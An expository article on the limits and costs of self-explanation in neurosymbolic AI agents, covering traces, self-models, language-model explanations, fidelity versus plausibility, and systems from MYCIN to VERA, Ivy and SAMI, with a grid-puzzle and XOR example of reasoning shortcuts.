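# How far neurosymbolic AI agents can explain themselves: costs and limits

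## What it means for an agent to explain itself

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines two older ways of building intelligent software, neural networks and symbolic programs. Neural networks learn from examples and are good at recognition, such as finding a face in a photograph. Symbolic programs work with explicit, readable statements and rules, and are good at reasoning in many steps, such as planning a route. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a prominent example in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics system in which a neural model and a symbolic proof system play complementary roles.

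Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* that people often call neurosymbolic systems self-explanatory because part of their reasoning uses readable symbols. How accurate this description is depends on what counts as an explanation and which part of the system produces it.

### Agents, neurosymbolic systems and self-explanation

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose its actions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a common design in which the agent holds beliefs about the world, uses them to pick a plan, and follows that plan until new information triggers a different one. This design does not require a neural network.

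In a neurosymbolic system, a trained neural network and an explicit symbolic reasoner both help produce the output. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, apply a strict test. The symbols must come with operators that have a defined meaning, and those operators must constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or running the system. A chatbot that calls an outside tool fails this test. So does a chatbot that writes out its reasoning in English, unless it also produces something like a query or a program that an explicit operator executes or checks. The strictness matters here because it separates readable rules that produced a decision from readable text that only accompanies it.

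A self-explanation is an account of an agent's behaviour that the agent itself produces, rather than one that an outside analyst works out. Rörbeck (2022), in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction. A system that people can interpret with enough effort is merely interpretable, while a self-explaining one automatically generates valid explanations for its own beliefs and actions. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and defined self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". Their definition allows a separate module to watch the agent and explain it, since the module becomes part of the extended system. They don't count event logs or rankings of influential input features as explanations, because both leave the explaining to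 the user. Only 24 of the 105 studies met their definition, and many of those described concepts or early prototypes.

"Self-explanation" has an older meaning in education research. In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) analysed what good and poor students said aloud while they studied worked-out mechanics problems. Learners in this line of research, which Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026) continue in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, explain the material to themselves to understand it better. An agent's self-explanation instead tells someone else why the agent acted as it did. Searches return both kinds of paper often enough that Beyer and colleagues had to filter out those on education.

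### A puzzle on a grid

*Scallop* (2023), which presents a programming language for joining neural networks to logical rules, includes a simplified Pac-Man game that illustrates these distinctions. An agent receives a picture of a maze on a 5-by-5 grid. Each cell is empty or shows the actor (the figure the agent steers), a flag or a ghost. The agent has to reach the flag without running into a ghost. Paul and colleagues turned the same pictures into a puzzle about the shortest safe path, with eight ghosts on every grid.

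The neural part classifies each cell separately, from an image of 20 by 20 pixels, as empty, actor, flag or ghost. In Scallop these labels carry probabilities, so the program might receive the fact that the actor is in cell (2,3) with probability 0.96. The symbolic part receives only the labels and applies a few rules to them. Roughly, a path leads from every cell to itself, a path that reaches one cell extends to any safe neighbouring cell, and a move is worth making if a path leads from the next cell to the flag. A program that also counts the moves can find the shortest route.

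Suppose the ghosts don't move and the grid looks like this, with A for the actor, F for the flag and G for a ghost.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | G | | G | | G |
| **Row 2** | | | G | | |
| **Row 3** | | A | G | F | |
| **Row 4** | | | G | | |
| **Row 5** | G | | | | G |

The flag is two cells away from the agent, but the agent takes six moves to reach it: two down, two right and two up. An observer asks why it took the long way round.

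Paul and colleagues describe a simple way to find a good answer by removing the ghosts one at a time and recomputing the shortest path after each removal. A ghost goes back on the grid only if removing it makes the path shorter; the explanation does not need the others. Here the four ghosts in the corners make no difference. Neither does the ghost at the top of column 3, because the route it blocks over the top also takes six moves. The other three ghosts in column 3 matter, since removing any one of them opens a route of two or four moves.

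The answer therefore needs only five of the 25 cells: the actor, the flag and three ghosts. If those five labels stay the same, no route can be shorter than six moves, whatever the other 20 cells contain. A set of features with this property is called a sufficient reason for the decision. If no feature can be dropped from the set, researchers also call it an abductive explanation.

### Three sources for the answer

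The agent could draw its answer from a trace of this run, a self-model of its design, or text that a language model generates.

A trace is a record of the steps an agent took on one occasion. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes storing the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan was triggered and why, so that an explainer component can consult them later. On the grid, the trace would hold the 25 labels and the search that followed. Traces typically fail by leaving things out. If the designers stored only the labels and the finished path, the trace would not include the routes the search rejected, and answering "why not straight across?" would require new computation, such as removing the ghosts one by one. *Explainable Planning* (2017) makes a related distinction between helping a person make sense of a plan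 and explaining why the planner made its decisions. Questions about what the agent would refuse to do in future are even harder, because there is no record to consult yet. The architecture for hazardous environments handles these with a dry run of the agent's reasoning.

A self-model is a stored description of the agent's own goals, methods and knowledge. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (2022) uses a format in which tasks describe the why, methods the how, and knowledge the what. For the grid agent, the task would be to reach the flag safely, the method would be to label the cells and then search for the shortest safe path, and the knowledge would cover ghosts and neighbouring cells. The agent could then answer, "I take the shortest path that avoids the ghosts." This answer is correct but general, and it does not mention the three ghosts that mattered. The agent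 can make its answer more specific by working through its self-model for one input and building a trace of the steps, as *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (2024) proposes for VERA, a learning environment for ecology.

The worse danger is that the description stops matching the program. If the engineers change the planner so that it keeps one cell away from every ghost but forget to update the self-model, the agent will keep giving the old answer, and readers won't be able to tell from the answer that it is wrong.

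The third source is text from a language model, which may either put the trace into ordinary prose or explain a decision it made itself. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, see problems with both. A model that retells a faithful record can over-interpret it, leave things out or invent causal claims. A model that explains its own decision generates the explanation by the same process as the decision, and they argue that it has no access to information about that process. The request for an explanation may also influence the decision. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have some privileged access, meaning that they can report on their own internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

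A language model trained on a lot of text about Pac-Man might write that the agent on the grid kept its distance because ghosts chase the player, even though the ghosts in this puzzle stand still and no rule in the program involves chasing. Other errors can be harder to spot. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning can give valid steps to the right answer without matching the computation the model performed.

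### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what produced the behaviour, and an explanation with high fidelity is called faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), like most recent work, distinguishes the two because a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to capture the computations that influenced the output.

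The story about chasing ghosts is plausible but unfaithful. For the opposite case, suppose that the picture in row 3, column 3 shows an empty cell, but the network labelled it "ghost". The agent answers that the search ruled out this cell because it was labelled "ghost". That is what happened inside the system, but a reader who looks at the picture and sees an empty cell will find the answer absurd. It is still more useful than the chasing story to anyone who wants to repair the agent, because it points to the network's mistake, which the chasing story would hide. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

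Fidelity also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and ask for a graded one. An answer that names two of the three relevant ghosts is more faithful than one that names none.

Nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision, so researchers measure the fidelity of its explanations with indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. For the symbolic part of the grid agent, they can test fidelity directly by changing a label, running the search again and checking whether the route changes as the explanation implies.

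### Local and global explanations

The watcher asked about one route on one grid, so the answer is a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour on every input. According to Beyer and colleagues, a local explanation should contain the important features, at least one reason, and the steps the agent took. A global explanation should describe what the system can do and its limits.

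For the grid agent, the three ghosts in column 3 are part of the local explanation. A global explanation might be that the agent never enters a cell labeled "ghost" and takes the shortest remaining route. The trace provides material for local explanations, and the self-model provides it for global ones. The global rule does not identify which ghosts mattered on this grid, and the local explanation gives little help in predicting what the agent will do on the next grid.

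The rules guarantee only that the agent never enters a cell the network has labeled as containing a ghost. If the network overlooks a ghost, the agent may enter that cell, so the global explanation should not say that the agent never enters a cell with a ghost in it.

### Where the symbolic trace stops

The symbolic trace starts from the network's labels. It shows which labels led to the path, but not why the network labelled a cell "ghost". Marra and colleagues note that such an explanation matches what the symbolic part computed but leaves unexplained how the network arrived at its symbols. Recording more would not help much. The network turns a cell's 400 pixels into a label through a layer of 128 artificial neurons, and a full log of their activity would be a list of numbers with no indication of what each one represents.

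Marra and colleagues consider neurosymbolic models typically interpretable by design, provided that the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. The second condition can fail unnoticed, because a system may give right answers even when its symbols don't represent the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this fault a reasoning shortcut.

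The symbolic part can at least reduce what is left to explain. Paul and colleagues work backwards from the decision, first finding the cells that the path depends on and then looking for the pixels that fixed each of those cells' labels. On their grids, the path depended on about 18 per cent of the cells on average, so most of the network's labels needed no explanation.

The final output is a set of pixels, and opinions differ on whether that is an explanation. Beyer and colleagues think it is not, citing medical images, where a specialist still has to connect the highlighted pixels to the diagnosis. Rörbeck goes further and holds that neural networks, which learn associations and not causes, can at best be interpretable. This view seems too strict for the grid, where a highlighted outline of a ghost would satisfy most people. It is more convincing when the reader cannot see at a glance what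 the pixels show.

### Four kinds of cost

A faithful self-explanation costs computing, design work, task performance and readers' effort.

The computing cost is the time and hardware needed to produce the explanation. On the grid puzzle, Paul and colleagues needed about eight minutes on average for an explanation with a guarantee, compared with one second for a heuristic explanation without one.

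The people who build the agent have to choose the labels, write the rules, decide what the trace should store and keep the self-model up to date. They would probably also have to change the agent's own program to support the dry run in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*.

Having to be explainable can make an agent worse at its task. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can degrade a system's performance, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that asking a language model for an explanation can make its predictions worse. But performance does not always suffer. On a grid puzzle, the neurosymbolic system of Paul and colleagues gave the right path length for every test grid, while a purely neural network did so for about 89 per cent. The puzzle favours the symbolic approach, however, because the system's designers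 knew the rules exactly, as they would for few practical tasks.

Readers' effort is the time and knowledge a person needs to use the explanation. Beyer and colleagues describe explanations as moving between comprehensibility and completeness, where a fully complete one would report everything the system did. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without expertise. The agent can take on some of this effort by running the search again for each ghost and reporting only the three relevant ones. The reader then doesn't have to work out from all 25 labels which ghosts mattered.

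## Agents built to explain themselves from records and self-models

### From MYCIN to Debrief

Some programs could explain their advice as early as the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. Its builders had worked with medical specialists to write its several hundred if-then rules. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules needed. When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These answers were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it used to produce its advice.

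William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and found that the explanations left out much of what a student needs. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the advice, so MYCIN could not give the reason. Other knowledge was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask physicians whether a small child was an alcoholic. MYCIN could display both conditions but had no record of why one came before the other.

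William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. In *XPLAIN* (1983), he stopped writing the adviser by hand and had a second program generate it from a store of medical facts and general principles of treatment. The second program kept a record of the derivation, so when the adviser lowered a dose because the patient's blood calcium was high, it could trace that instruction back to calcium's effect on the heart's rhythm. For this to work, someone had to write down the justification in a form the program could use, in addition to describing the treatment itself.

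*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (W. Lewis Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions after a mission. Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, reran the decision, and then varied details of the situation to find out which ones had mattered. Removing ghosts from the grid one at a time uses the same method. Replay saves storage, but it assumes that the agent still decides as it did during the mission. If the agent has learned something since, the replay may produce reasons that played no part in the original decision.

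Other designers stored the agent's reasons for acting. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes an agent by Harbers and colleagues that keeps a behaviour log of the past beliefs, goals and actions it may need for explanations. When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log. Van Lent and colleagues built a similar system for the computer-controlled characters in Full Spectrum Command, a military training game. After a session, the system extracts the main events and decisions from a replay log. Such logs can show that an agent had a goal, but they do not close Clancey's gap, because they contain the designers' reasons for giving it that goal only if somebody entered them.

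### Logs attached to a robot's plan

A robot's behaviour comes from several modules, such as those for planning, object recognition, steering and gripping, but explanation tools for robots have mostly dealt with one module at a time. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) uses the robot's plan to combine information from different modules. A task planner divides the robot's job into steps, and a shared logging interface attaches information from the modules, such as navigation feedback or a visual heatmap, to the relevant step. A heatmap typically highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. When someone asks about the robot's past behaviour, a language model selects the relevant steps and combines their logs into one answer, which can include text and images.

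The test used 180 questions about six plans in two domains to measure how well the system selected relevant steps. It was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected steps that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant steps that the system selects). If a question concerns two steps and the system returns both plus an irrelevant one, recall is 1, precision is two thirds, and the F1 score is 0.8.

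The language model scored 0.91. A method that needs less computation, comparing numerical representations of the texts, scored 0.62, and a matcher based on syntax and keywords scored 0.02. People probably rarely use the planner's words. For example, the question "What took you so long with my coffee?" shares no words with the step "navigate to kitchen".

These scores cover only selection. The language model also writes the final answer, and it could pick the right steps but still misdescribe what their logs contain. Checking for this would require comparing each statement in the answer with the log entry behind it. A preliminary study with 30 people suggests that users prefer the combined explanations to raw logs and to explanations from the planner alone, but this preference may reflect fluency rather than accuracy.

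The attached material also varies in how accurately it reflects what the agent did. The planner directly records which step ran, but a heatmap is only an estimate of what mattered to a network, and careful storage cannot improve that estimate.

Designers can leave out the language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) describes a system that represents a scene as relations between objects and chooses a basic action from them. Its explanation module picks out the relations that most strongly support the chosen action and records how the action should change the scene. If a person wants a sentence, the module fills in a template for that type of action. The template has slots only for what the trace contains, so it cannot add a cause that is missing from the trace. But someone has to write a template for every type of action, and the templates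 cannot answer questions their author did not expect. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) finds a related weakness in earlier work that turned a robot's records into a narrative. The reader cannot ask for more once the system has generated the narrative.

An agent with a complete log still needs a way to turn it into explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) assesses a service robot that performs tasks such as serving coffee and logs what it did and why. The log can support answers to a broad range of questions, and those answers are reliable because the planner writes the log, but developers have to extract them by hand. Beyer and colleagues do not count event logs as explanations, so in their terms the robot has the information it needs to explain itself but lacks the ability to do so. The paper also assesses a simulation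 of search-and-rescue drones, built around explicit goals and plans, that produces explanations automatically from logs of the running system. The difference comes from the design work that went into retrieving and presenting the logged information.

The storage these records need depends mostly on what the designers attach to them. The labels for a 25-cell grid take up a few bytes, while an uncompressed greyscale heatmap of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 0.3 megabytes. A robot that saved 30 such heatmaps a second would fill about 33 gigabytes an hour. Saving one for each plan step takes up almost no space by comparison, but it leaves no record of what the network did between the saved moments.

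### The Task-Method-Knowledge self-model

A log describes only one run. For more general questions, Ashok Goel and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology give their agents a self-model made of tasks, methods and knowledge, like the one sketched earlier for the grid agent. They call the format Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK).

A task describes a goal. It lists the inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before the agent starts, and those that should hold once it has finished, and it points to a method for achieving the goal. In VERA, the learning environment for ecology, the top-level task is to finish an experiment. This task takes a VERA project as input and produces a conceptual model of an ecological system. It has two subtasks, editing the model and finishing a simulation.

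A method is a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle in which three guards and three prisoners have to cross a river without breaking a safety rule about their numbers. The method for bringing a guard back has states for boarding the boat, crossing, getting off, success and failure. Each move requires a safe arrangement of guards and prisoners before and after it, and if either is unsafe, the method passes to the failure state. The instruction "move a guard back while keeping everyone safe" means much the same, but a program could not use it to check whether a move is allowed.

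Knowledge defines the terms that tasks and methods use. For the puzzle, it includes concepts, such as a boat or a configuration (how many guards and prisoners are on each bank). It also includes instances of those concepts, such as the starting configuration with everybody on the right bank, and relations, such as that a boat can carry a passenger. The condition "safe" is usable only because it refers to configurations the model defines.

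Because the three parts refer to one another, a program can follow a series of "why" questions through them. For example, crossing the river is a state in the method for returning a guard, and that method serves a subgoal of getting everyone across. The series ends at the top-level task, which, like the tetracycline rule in MYCIN, has no justification unless a designer has added one.

### One question through the VERA tutor

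*Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* follows a learner's question, "How can I best utilise the output of the system in VERA?", through VERA's explanation module, which combines the TMK self-model with the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The language model first sorts the question into one of three classes: questions about methods, other questions the module can answer, and questions it cannot answer. This question begins with "how" but asks for advice rather than a procedure, and the language model puts it in the second class. The module therefore loads the whole self-model. For a question about a method, it would have loaded only tasks and methods and prompted the language model to reason through the steps.

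Next, a search program compares the question with the entries in the self-model and returns the four most similar. The top entry, which describes the explanation module, has a similarity of 65.16 per cent. The others are "ecology model" at 65.04 per cent, "what if experiment" at 64.32 and "user" at 63.24. The four scores are within two percentage points of each other, and the top entry has little to do with using the results of a simulation.

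The language model then drafts an answer from these entries and refines it. The final answer recommends analysing the simulation results, changing parameters and running "what if" scenarios to predict how an ecological system would respond.

The prompt instructs the language model to answer only from the files it receives and to say when they do not contain the information. It also specifies one or two sentences, but the published answer has four. The model can therefore break an instruction in its prompt, unlike MYCIN, which had to follow its rules. The extra length did no harm here, but the ban on invented content is the same kind of instruction, so the model could break it too.

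The test of the module used 66 questions adapted from published question banks. A developer of the module rated each answer as high, medium or low on recall, precision and accuracy, and another research scientist reviewed some of the ratings. Of the 198 ratings, 197 were "high" and one, for precision on a question about using VERA's output, was "medium". A "high" for accuracy meant that the answer was mostly correct and verifiable, so it could still contain small errors.

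The uniformly high ratings are hard to interpret. The test included no rival system, so a reader cannot tell whether the ratings were due to the self-model or whether the language model would have done as well with a plain user manual. The developers acknowledge that their familiarity with the module may have influenced how they worded the questions and interpreted the answers.

A larger problem for fidelity is that the questions are, by the paper's description, high-level and independent of context. Typical ones are about what kind of data VERA learns from or who is responsible for it. One question is "Why did my simulation give this particular output?", but the stages described above retrieve only entries from the self-model, not a record of the learner's own simulation. The module can explain how VERA's simulations work in general, but it could not find out that, say, an unrealistic birth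 rate for rabbits had wiped out the grass in this learner's simulation. A "high" rating for such an answer is evidence that it described VERA well, but little evidence that it was faithful to a particular run.

### Two related systems, SAMI and Ivy

SAMI, another agent from Georgia Tech, comes closer to explaining single events. It reads online students' introductory posts and suggests classmates with similar interests. Kim, Islam and Goel report that SAMI has run for ten semesters and served more than 11,000 users (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues). Users often asked for corrections to what it had stored about them.

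Kim, Islam and Goel added a second layer that uses a TMK model of SAMI to trace such mistakes. In their example, a student writes, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul," and SAMI stores Seoul as the student's current location. After the student objects, the second layer traces the mistake to the step that extracts facts from the introduction. It replaces Seoul with Atlanta in the knowledge base and reports each action to the student.

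This explanation concerns one student and one error, and the student can check the outcome. It locates the error well enough to repair it. Like the trace on the grid, it does not extend into the network, so it does not show why the language model mistook a birthplace for a current location. The 11,000 users are evidence that people use SAMI, but not of how often the second layer finds the right step.

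Ivy, a coach for an online course on artificial intelligence, uses TMK models of the skills it teaches. Its answers explain how to solve a problem rather than what Ivy did, so they are not self-explanations. They are still useful evidence because Ivy's developers measured how closely a language model's writing follows a TMK model.

In *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI*, Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues (2025) asked Ivy 30 questions five times each and had language models judge the answers. Ivy used the right files for 90 per cent of the relevant questions. On average, 83 per cent of the content of its draft answers came directly from those files, and the final answers kept 72 per cent of the content of the drafts. According to the judges, most of the additions elaborated on the files and were not factual errors. An agent that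 explained itself this way would mix content from its self-model with content it improvised, without marking which was which. Ivy also struggled with questions about specific problem instances, which VERA's test mostly left out.

A more detailed model might help. Dass, Bowlin and colleagues compared Ivy with a basic TMK model, Ivy with a detailed one like that described above, and two versions of GPT without a TMK model, one of which could search the course transcripts. Each system answered 20 questions. For each skill, the expert who had built its model judged the answers and also rated, from 0 to 2, how clearly they broke a problem into parts.

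| System | Correct | Partly correct or unsure | Incorrect | Breaks problem into parts (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy, detailed model | 13 | 3 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Ivy, basic model | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1.30 |
| GPT with course transcripts | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.70 |
| GPT alone | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0.60 |

GPT gave far more correct answers with either TMK model than without one. With the detailed model, it gave no more correct answers than with the basic one and two more wrong ones, though with 20 questions this could easily be chance. The detailed model did improve the ratings for structure. Readers may trust an answer more when it names states and conditions, because it looks more like a proper explanation, but here such answers were no more likely to be right. The paper says that with a detailed model the wording may vary but "the logic cannot drift". However, four of the 20 answers given with the detailed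 model were wrong, which suggests that the logic can drift or that some of the models were faulty.

According to the paper, the ratings in the last column are averages over fully correct answers only. But GPT alone had three such answers, and three ratings of 0, 1 or 2 cannot average 0.60, so the averages seem to come from a different set of ratings.

### What a self-model costs to build and keep

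VERA's core developers wrote its self-model by hand from the software documentation, then manually converted it into a format the language model could read. The more detail they include, the more work this takes. Working from documentation is convenient, but any difference between the documentation and the program carries over into the self-model and the explanations based on it.

Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues put the time needed for each of Ivy's skills at about seven hours. Understanding the lesson took one to two hours, the first draft another one to two, revision after feedback from colleagues one hour, and finalising one more. These steps add up to four to six hours, and the colleagues' reviews may account for some of the rest.

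Dass, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach*, tried to reduce this work by having a language model write the first draft. They gave Google's Gemini 3 the course materials, documentation on TMK and a strict template for each of the three components. They produced 24 models, 23 for the course on artificial intelligence and one for naming compounds in organic chemistry. Experts then corrected the drafts. Corrections took a mean of 1.9 hours for the five models the team timed, compared with six to seven hours to build a model entirely by hand.

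That is a reduction of roughly two thirds, though the two figures do not cover quite the same work. The older one comes from developers' own logs and includes reading the lesson and collecting reviews, while the newer one covers turning a draft into a usable model. The sample of five models is also small, and the developers had more experience with TMK by then.

All of the drafts fitted the template, with no missing fields, but on average only 45 per cent of the tasks in a draft had a method attached. After the experts' corrections, the figure was 95 per cent. A task without a method states a goal but not how to reach it, so a draft could pass every format check and still lack the information needed to answer "how" questions. Even after correction, the knowledge component defined only 35 per cent of the types of input and output that the methods used, up from 14 per cent.

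When a draft described a task wrongly, the experts often also had to correct the methods and definitions that depended on it. The same would happen during maintenance, since one change to an agent's program can affect a task and everything that refers to it. Dass, Puri and colleagues measured the time needed to produce a first usable version, but not the time needed to maintain it. A lesson on planning may stay the same for years, while a working agent's program can change every week. Automatic drafting may help, because when the team regenerated nine models from the same materials, the results were nearly identical. Consistent drafts can still be wrong, however, so somebody who knows the program would still have to read each new one. A log doesn't need this upkeep if the running program writes it.

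### Agents built on explicit knowledge

A self-model can become outdated because it is separate from the program it describes. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues would avoid this by building agents that reason with explicit knowledge. They argue that systems based on machine learning cannot explain themselves, and that research on explaining such systems hides the problem by changing the meaning of "explanation" to include rationales made up afterwards, which may have no causal connection to the decision. They recommend using machine learning only for parts that need no explanation, such as motor control, and leaving interpretation and decisions to symbolic reasoning.

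In their demonstration, two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, look for a man's lost keys. The ground vehicle, which leads, translates his typed request into a formal language of unambiguous concepts and puts a plan for finding a lost object on its agenda. The plan's three preconditions are knowing what kind of object is missing, what it looks like and where its owner last saw it. His request gives only the kind of object, so the ground vehicle asks him about the other two before it proposes a search to the drone.

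Panels on the screen show the robots' interpretation of the request, their agendas and their reasoning in English. An observer who wonders why the robot asked what the keys look like can see the unmet precondition in the agenda. The explanation and the behaviour come from the same structure, as they did in MYCIN. The robots also adapt their reports to the listener. The ground vehicle tells the drone that the keys are north of the couch, but tells the man that they are behind the couch.

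The argument depends on knowing in advance which parts people will want explained. Nirenburg and colleagues compare asking about motor control to asking a robot how it keeps its balance, which few users would do. But in their demonstration, a separate layer of the software also controls how the robots move through each zone of the apartment, and the panels leave this out. Somebody who has lost his keys might naturally ask, "Why did it take you ten minutes to look behind the couch?", and the panels would not show the answer. Like the grid agent's trace, the panels also cover only what happens after a network has recognised the objects.

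Nirenburg and colleagues' case against language models is partly empirical, and experiments on how such models explain themselves bear on it more directly than a demonstration can. Their alternative requires people to write and maintain knowledge, including concepts, word meanings and plans with their preconditions. They describe this groundwork as quite mature. However, their demonstration covers one request in one apartment, and they present it as an illustration without measuring how often the panels answer what users want to know.

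### Labelling the fidelity of each part

Most of these systems combine parts that differ in fidelity into one continuous text. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose telling readers how faithful each part is. Their proposal is aimed at industries such as drug manufacturing, where regulations prescribe the steps for handling a problem and auditors check them afterwards.

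In one example, a factory has found a fault in production and must classify it as minor, major or critical. A formal model of the process determines when this step happens. A language model then reads the description of the fault, relevant procedures and past cases, and proposes a class. A layer between the two models checks that the proposal is one of the three permitted values and that a critical fault triggers the required notice to the regulator. If a check fails, the language model has to try again.

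An auditor can use the process model to find out when and why the step ran, and the record of the checks to find out whether the system followed the formal rules. Rombach and colleagues regard the trace from the process model as faithful by construction. But the auditor's only evidence of what led to the classification is the language model's stated reasons, which may not match its computation. Rombach and colleagues therefore want explanations to mark each part as either guaranteed by the structure of the system or a best effort.

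Applied to the factory, a labelled explanation might look like this:

- **Guaranteed:** The classification step ran because the fault report was complete.
- **Best effort:** The language model chose "major" because two earlier faults involved the same raw material.
- **Guaranteed:** "Major" is a permitted value, and the notification rule did not apply.

The labels describe the explanation's fidelity, not the correctness of the decision it explains. The last line would still be true if the fault were critical and the language model had underrated it. The wording of the labels matters because a reader could wrongly take "guaranteed" to mean that the factory had handled the fault properly.

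Under the same scheme, the planner's log entries in the robot pipeline could carry the stronger label, but the language model's summary of them could not. Every sentence of VERA's answer would be a best effort because a language model wrote it, even though the answer drew on entries from a hand-built self-model. SAMI could guarantee that it had replaced Seoul with Atlanta, since the knowledge base records the change.

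Rombach and colleagues offer a research agenda and acknowledge that its feasibility has not yet been demonstrated. They also concede that the added complexity may not be worthwhile where little is at stake. They base part of their case on the transparency duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, which they expected to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

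### Evidence from a system's own builders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who built the systems. Their reports are good evidence that a design can work at all, and are usually the only source on how it works inside. What they report about failures is also fairly credible, since builders have little reason to exaggerate them. For this reason, Ivy's trouble with specific problem instances is more informative than VERA's 197 high ratings.

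Builders can guard against some of their own bias by hiding which system wrote each answer. Seven members of Ivy's development team did this when they compared its answers with those of a GPT system that searched the course transcripts. In 140 evaluations, each allowing a vote for both or neither, Ivy received 115 votes and the GPT system 75. But one of Ivy's published answers contains "Painted(Ladder) & Painted(Ceiling)", a notation from its TMK model, so developers who had worked with such models could probably guess which system wrote it.

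The standard of comparison can be biased too. Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues also scored Ivy's answers by their similarity to expected answers that the developers wrote by tracing through the TMK models. Ivy averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable check on whether Ivy uses its model, but if the model contained an error, the expected answer would contain it too, and Ivy would score higher for repeating it. The robot pipeline's test has an advantage here because other people can read a question and a plan and judge for themselves which steps are relevant.

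An outsider could test fidelity more directly by changing one part of an agent's program, but not its self-model, and asking the same questions again. If the explanations depend on what the program does, they should change too. VERA's answers would stay the same after any such change because its explanation module uses only the self-model.

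## Experiments on whether learned symbols mean what they say

The symbolic trace begins with the neural part's labels, so an explanation drawn from it depends on what those labels mean. To test what they mean, researchers need data that records the true concepts in every input, such as whether a street scene contains a red light. They can then score a system's concepts separately from its final answers.

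Developers often train neurosymbolic systems on final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the rules produce the right answers from its concepts, but it doesn't check whether the concepts are correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, suspect that people overlook this problem because in ordinary logic programming a symbol's name matches its meaning.

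### Two bits and an exclusive-or

Suppose a system receives two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and has to compute their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One network reads both pictures, one at a time, and is trained only on pairs of pictures and the right answers. The network can read a picture of 0 as either 0 or 1, and likewise a picture of 1, so there are four possible mappings.

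| How the network reads the pictures | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Fits the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 (intended) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 (reversed) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The reversed mapping answers every pair correctly. Given a 1 followed by a 0, the system answers 1 and explains that the first picture shows a 0 and the second a 1. Like every explanation this system gives, this one is faithful to the symbolic part, because the rule did use those two values, but wrong about both pictures. More data would not help, since there are only four possible pairs and the correct and reversed mappings both get all of them right.

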